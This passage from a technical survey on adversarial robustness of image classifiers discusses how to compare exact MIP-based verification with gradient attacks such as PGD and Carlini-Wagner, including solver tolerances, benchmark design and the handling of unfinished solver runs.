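The tools gave 773 definite answers, of which eight (1%) were wrong. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For instance, several tools reported adversarial examples when the budget was 99.9% of the minimum distortion, where none exist. If the minimum distortion is 0.05, that budget falls short by only 0.00005.

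Some of the known answers are less certain than others. The MIP that computes the minimum distortion also has tolerances, which could matter at 99.99%. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues used a gradient method to search for the decision boundary from 50 random starting points, and counted the network as robust if the search failed. A failed search is strong evidence of robustness but not proof. None of the eight wrong answers came from those 22 problems.

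The 225 problems can't reveal false certificates, because a tool that always returned "robust" would get every one right. Troxell and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with budgets larger than the minimum distortion, which exposed a bug in one popular verifier. An optional MIP step checked the possible misclassifications one by one but returned only the result of the last check. If an earlier check found an adversarial example and the last one did not, the tool issued a false certificate. The developers have since fixed the bug. Troxell and colleagues do not name the verifier or report how often the bug produced a wrong answer.

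### How to check an exact answer

Running an adversarial example once through the deployed network exposes any false attack. The run should use the same number format, software, hardware and image preparation as the real system. The check should also recompute the distance from the original image, in case rounding has pushed the example outside the perturbation budget.

An adversarial example is more likely to survive rounding if the solver must make the wrong class win by at least a small amount. In the one-ReLU network, requiring a margin of −0.001 instead of zero moves the nearest example from 0.8333 to 0.8339. The required amount should be larger than the solver's tolerance and the rounding error in the scores. A study needs to state the amount because it slightly increases the reported distance.

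If the claim concerns image files, the adversarial example must have whole-number pixel values. After rounding, one can classify the image again and, if the attack no longer works, try changing individual pixels by one grey level. If that fails too, an 8-bit example may still exist. The perturbation budget should also be a whole number of grey levels. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 equals 25.5 levels, so an 8-bit attack can use only 25.

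A gradient attack can sometimes disprove a certificate, as PGD would have done on Zombori and colleagues' first network with a hidden switch. Another test is to add tiny random changes to the weights and run the solver again. This exposes the nine-pixel version of the switch only if the solver's answer no longer depends on the same rounding error.

A paper that reports an exact result should also report the solver tolerances, the optimality gap and the number format. If an attack and a solver return distances that differ by less than the tolerance, the difference is not evidence that either found a closer example. Similarly, a proven margin of 0.0000001 is not evidence of robustness when the solver allows its constraints to be off by 0.000001, because the allowed error is larger than the margin.

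## What a fair comparison requires

On one MNIST network, PGD missed 43% of the images that an exact attack could break. On other small networks, a pool of gradient attacks found adversarial examples only 2% to 4% farther from the original image than the closest possible one. These results are compatible, because the first group counted missed images and the second measured excess distance. The first group also ran a single PGD attack with unreported settings, while the second spent about three months tuning seven attacks.

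### The comparisons side by side

The table covers studies that ran a gradient attack and an exact solver or verifier on the same images. Each share "found" is a share of the vulnerable images, excluding those the network misclassified without an attack.

| Study | Norm and question | Wrong class | Network | Gradient attack | Solver's time | Unfinished runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
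| Carlini and colleagues | L-infinity, minimum distance | Each of nine | MNIST, under 100 hidden units | Carlini-Wagner | Limit not stated | Kept at the closest distance found | Nearest example 11.6% closer, finished runs |
| Marro and Lombardi | L-infinity, minimum distance | Any | MNIST and CIFAR-10, up to 1,800 ReLUs | Seven attacks, tuned by hand | 2 hours | Left out | Pool 4.1% and 2.2% too far |
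| Tjeng and colleagues | L-infinity, fixed budget | Any | MNIST and CIFAR-10, 400 to 107,496 ReLUs | PGD, settings not reported | 20 minutes | Given as a range | PGD found 57–89% where the solver always finished |
| Gowal and colleagues | L-infinity, fixed budget | Any | MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 200 steps, 10 restarts | 10 minutes | Counted as errors | PGD found at least 66–94% |
| Zhang and colleagues, BaB-Attack | L-infinity, fixed budget | Any | MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1,300 to 6,200 ReLUs, hard images only | AutoAttack, and PGD with 500 restarts | 1 hour | Counted as failures | Solver broke 56 of 3,200 images that the baseline had missed |
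| Khalil and colleagues | L-infinity, fixed budget | Runner-up | Binarised, 200 to 1,000 units | Iterated FGSM | 30 minutes | Common at larger budgets | Solver finished every image only on 200 units at 0.01 |
| Jia and Rinard | L-infinity, fixed budget | Any | Binarised, convolutional | PGD, 100 steps | Under 0.01 seconds needed | None | PGD found 34–70% |
| Deng and colleagues | L0, fixed budget | Any | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 384 to 4,504 units | σ-zero | 30 minutes at five pixels | Counted separately | σ-zero found 100% at three pixels, 76–100% at five |

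The small gaps measure excess distance, while most of the large ones measure the share of images missed. The same attack can have a small gap of one kind and a large gap of the other. Suppose an attack always returns a distance 5% too large. At a budget ε, it misses exactly those images whose minimum distortion lies between ε/1.05 and ε. For ε = 0.2, that range is 0.190 to 0.2. The attack misses 4.8% of the vulnerable images if their minimum distortions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, but 40% if training has pushed 40% of them into that range.

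Differences in the strength of the baseline explain another part of the spread. On two CIFAR-10 networks where Tjeng and colleagues' PGD had missed many images, the stronger attacks in the BaB-Attack study later missed at most one. The row for the BaB-Attack study covers only images on which the baseline had failed. The binarised networks are hard for gradient attacks, and nobody had fully adapted the baselines to that difficulty.

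The 11.6% in the first row may also be partly due to the choice of norm. Carlini and colleagues applied Carlini-Wagner to L-infinity and L1, but they note that the version they used was originally built to minimise L2 distance. When Croce and Hein tested Carlini-Wagner on L2 with two similarly tiny MNIST networks, the distances it found were only 2.7% and 6.9% above the exact minimum. The two studies used different networks, so this is only weak evidence that the norm matters.

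### Five images and two attacks

A summary figure can rank two attacks in the wrong order. In an invented example with five images, attack A fails on the last two and attack B succeeds on all five.

| Image | Minimum distortion | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.20 | fails | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.30 | fails | 0.31 |

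B is better on every image. But if each attack's average covers only its own successes, A looks much stronger, with an average of 0.110 against B's 0.167. This is because A's average leaves out the images it failed on, whose adversarial examples are the farthest away. On the three images that both attacks broke, the averages are 0.110 for A and 0.105 for B, which correctly ranks B ahead.

An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every image. *AttackBench* therefore records each attack's success rate in that setting and treats anything below 100% as a sign of a fault in the attack or its implementation.

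The median is safer than the average if each failure counts as an infinite distance. The medians are then 0.16 for A, 0.155 for B and 0.15 for the exact attack. But A's median would still be 0.16 if A had succeeded on the last two images at any distance above 0.16, so the median doesn't measure how well an attack does on the harder half of the images.

Success rates at a fixed budget have a different weakness, because they depend on exactly where the budget falls:

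| Budget | Attack A | Attack B | Exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.16 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.31 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

At 0.20, A and B look equally good, and both clearly worse than the exact attack. B fails on the fourth image there because its distance is 5% too large. At 0.16, the three attacks look the same.

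The ranking of real classifiers also depends on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports that changing the L2 budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Plotting the success rate against the budget avoids having to pick a single budget.

The optimality score in *AttackBench* condenses such a curve into one number, and it works equally well with exact distances as the reference. If every image is correctly classified at the start, an attack's credit on each image is the amount by which its distance falls below the largest minimum distortion, here 0.30, or zero if the attack fails. The exact attack's total is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.70, compared with 0.675 for B and 0.57 for A. Dividing by the exact attack's total gives scores of 96% for B and 81% for A.

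### The same problem for both methods

The two methods must attack the same images, and the study must report how it handles images that the network already misclassifies. These images have a minimum distortion of zero, so including them lowers the average distortion for both methods. In a fixed-budget test, they raise both methods' error rates equally, which makes the gap between the methods look proportionally smaller.

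The sample must also be large enough to contain some misses. On the 4,804-ReLU network at a budget of 0.1, PGD missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000. A random sample of 100 images would have contained none of them about 76% of the time, and the researchers might then have reported that PGD was as good as the solver.

The study should report both distances for each image, because the same average can come from small errors on every image or large errors on a few. Publishing the pairs, as Marro and Lombardi did in the UG100 dataset, also lets others recompute the comparison with a different rule for handling failures.

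A fair comparison also requires both attacks to use the same norm, pixel range and definition of success. If an L1 solver is compared with L-infinity PGD on the number of changed pixels, the solver wins because its objective favours changing few pixels. An attack that may leave the valid pixel range, as the first version of SparseFool could, has an easier task. A solver that must make the wrong class score 20% higher than the others, as Fischetti and Jo required, will return larger distances than an attack that only has to cross the decision boundary.

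Two attacks can have the same average error when each must reach a specified wrong class, but different errors when any wrong class counts. Suppose a classifier has two wrong classes, whose nearest adversarial examples are at distances 0.10 and 0.20. One attack finds examples at 0.10 and 0.26, and another at 0.13 and 0.20. Both are 15% too far on average as targeted attacks, but as untargeted attacks the first is exact and the second is 30% too far. A targeted gap, like the one in the first row of the table, therefore can't be read as an untargeted gap.

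### A baseline that somebody has tuned

Researchers should test each attack on the task it was designed for, or adapt it properly. PGD looks for an adversarial example anywhere within its budget and does not minimise the distance to the original image, so the distance it reaches is not a measure of the minimum. *AttackBench* adds a search over budgets to such attacks and keeps the closest adversarial example they find, since many implementations return only the last one. With this search, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, higher than any of the attacks designed to minimise distance.

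Versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. Two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.0% and 39.1% for L-infinity on ImageNet. The stronger one used a loss that ignores the scale of the classifier's scores, while the weaker one used the cross-entropy loss by default. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and a version in another library only about 26%. The second version was weaker because it started each run from five random points instead of one. Extra starts usually make an attack stronger, but these used up the allowance before the search could reach smaller budgets.

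Step counts also matter, though less. With Marro and Lombardi's slower settings, the distances found by Carlini-Wagner alone were 17.5% too large on MNIST and 10.7% too large on CIFAR-10. With the faster settings, the errors were 22.6% and 17.4%. Comparing a solver with the faster version would therefore have shown a gap on CIFAR-10 more than 50% larger.

Settings tuned on the test images may suit only those images. Marro and Lombardi set aside the first 250 test images of each dataset for tuning and left them out of the results. *Adversarial Frontiers* goes further by using separate classifiers, choosing its pools on 17 defences and testing them on 13 others. On those 13, the pools' average optimality scores differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

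### How much computation each method gets

Whether the solver and the gradient attack need equal computation depends on the question. If a study measures how far the attack stops from the minimum, the solver can run for as long as it needs, because its answer is valid however long it takes to finish. Of the two computation limits, only the attack's affects the gap, so the study must state it. If the study asks which method finds closer examples with the same computation, both need the same limit.

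The number of steps is a poor measure of how much computation a gradient attack uses. Some attacks run the network once forwards and once backwards per step, while others run restarts or a search over constants inside each step. *AttackBench* therefore counts every forward and backward pass and stops each attack at 2,000 passes per image.

The number of passes allowed per image can change which attack does better. In L1, the pools in *Adversarial Frontiers* matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes per image and on all 13 with 12,000. In L2, AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at its usual budget, and the smallest pool already matched or beat it on 12 of 13 defences.

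A MIP solver spends its time solving linear programs, so the number of passes through the network doesn't measure how much computation it uses. Both kinds of attack have to be compared by running time on stated hardware. Even then, equal times can allow different amounts of computation, since an hour on eight processor cores and a graphics card allows more than an hour on one core.

The time limit should also cover preparation. Tjeng and colleagues applied their 20-minute limit only to the final search. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, computing the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds per image. When they switched to symmetric bounds, this preparation averaged more than an hour.

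If a gradient attack supplies the solver's starting point, the total time should include the time the attack took. Carlini and colleagues started their solver this way, as did Marro and Lombardi. The result is still a valid minimum when the solver finishes, but the solving time is that of the two methods combined.

### Unfinished runs

In the five-image example, suppose the solver finishes only the first three images, which are the easy ones. Its average distance is then 0.10, while the true average over all five is 0.16. Comparing 0.10 with B's five-image average of 0.167 would suggest that B's average is 67% too large, when it is actually 4.4% too large.

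The other two images can stay in the comparison if each is given an interval for its minimum distortion. Suppose that before it stopped, the solver had certified lower limits of 0.12 for the fourth image and 0.22 for the fifth. B's own examples, at 0.21 and 0.31, give the upper limits. The average minimum distortion over all five images must lie between 0.128 and 0.164, so B's examples are on average between 2% and 30% farther away than necessary. At a budget of 0.20, the fifth image is certified to have no adversarial example and only the fourth is undecided, so the exact success rate is either 60% or 80%.

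The other treatments in the table can bias the result. Keeping an unfinished run at the gradient attack's own distance, or counting it as a solver failure, makes the attack look better than it is. Counting the run as an error makes the attack look worse, and leaving it out could bias the result in either direction.

Tjeng and colleagues ran the same MIP with three solvers, on a network with 4,804 ReLUs and with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Their runs are a good test of interval reporting.

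| Solver | Adversarial error, at least | Adversarial error, at most | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Cbc | 4.30% | 4.82% | 18.9 s |
| GLPK | 3.50% | 7.30% | 35.8 s |

PGD found an error rate of 4.11%. All three intervals contain 4.38%, so the solvers' results are consistent and differ only in how much each solver had resolved when time ran out. Reporting only the errors found would have made the exact attack look better than PGD with Cbc as the solver and worse with GLPK.

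### What beating one baseline can establish

*Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (not the group that built BaB-Attack), reports L-infinity distances 18% to 31% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. The result is not exact, though readers could easily think it is because the attack uses a solver.

The method sets every ReLU on or off according to the current image, which makes the network linear. It then solves a convex program for the nearest image that this linear version assigns to the target class, with a penalty for moving far from the current image. It updates the ReLU states at the new image and repeats until they stop changing. At that point the linear version and the real network give the same output for the image, so it is an adversarial example for the real network. If the states keep changing, the method raises the penalty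 and tries again. It cannot rule out a closer adversarial example with a different pattern of ReLU states.

The attacks targeted each of the nine wrong labels for the first 500 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every attack succeeded. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. In the table, "easiest" means the label with the smallest distance for each image, and "average" covers all nine labels.

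| Data and norm | Label | Iterated fast gradient | Carlini-Wagner | Convex programming | Reduction from Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Easiest | 0.0046 | 0.0051 | 0.0035 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Average | 0.0198 | 0.0181 | 0.0149 | 18% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | Easiest | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 3% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | Average | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 3% |
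| CIFAR-10, L2 | Easiest | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Average | 0.740 | 0.648 | 0.645 | 0.5% |

Even without an exact solver, the result proves that the baseline, Carlini-Wagner, overestimated the minimum distance on CIFAR-10. The true minimum can't be larger than the distance the new method found, so Carlini-Wagner's L-infinity distances were at least 46% too large on average for the easiest label and at least 21% too large over all labels.

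The comparison with Carlini-Wagner proves much less about gradient attacks in general. For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, the older iterated fast gradient attack beat Carlini-Wagner. If Zhang and colleagues had kept the closer adversarial example from the two attacks for each image, the baseline's average distance would have been 0.0046 or less, and the reduction at most 24%. In *AttackBench*, an L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10. It scored 62.5%, about the same as single-step FGSM, although the benchmark had cut the attack's usual number of steps to fit the allowance. Beating Carlini-Wagner by a large margin in L-infinity is therefore easier than its reputation suggests.

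The size of the advantage also depends on running time. Zhang and colleagues report that the 18% reduction took twice Carlini-Wagner's running time. With equal time the reduction was 13%, and with a third of the time the two methods reached similar distances. They do not give the step counts or search settings for Carlini-Wagner, so a reader can't tell whether it would have found smaller distances with more time.

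The comparison may also have included images that the network already misclassified. The CIFAR-10 network was only about 57% accurate, and the paper does not mention removing its errors. If they were included, the network already gave one of the nine "wrong" labels to roughly 215 of the 500 images, so the minimum distance for the easiest label was zero for those images. The 31% difference is also only 0.0016 in absolute terms, or about 0.4 of a grey level.

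None of these figures shows how close the convex method itself came to the minimum. Checking a sample of images exactly might have been practical, since Tjeng and colleagues' solver averaged 3.69 seconds per image on an MNIST network that also had 400 ReLUs. But that network was trained to resist attacks, and the solver worked within a fixed budget, so an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could take longer.
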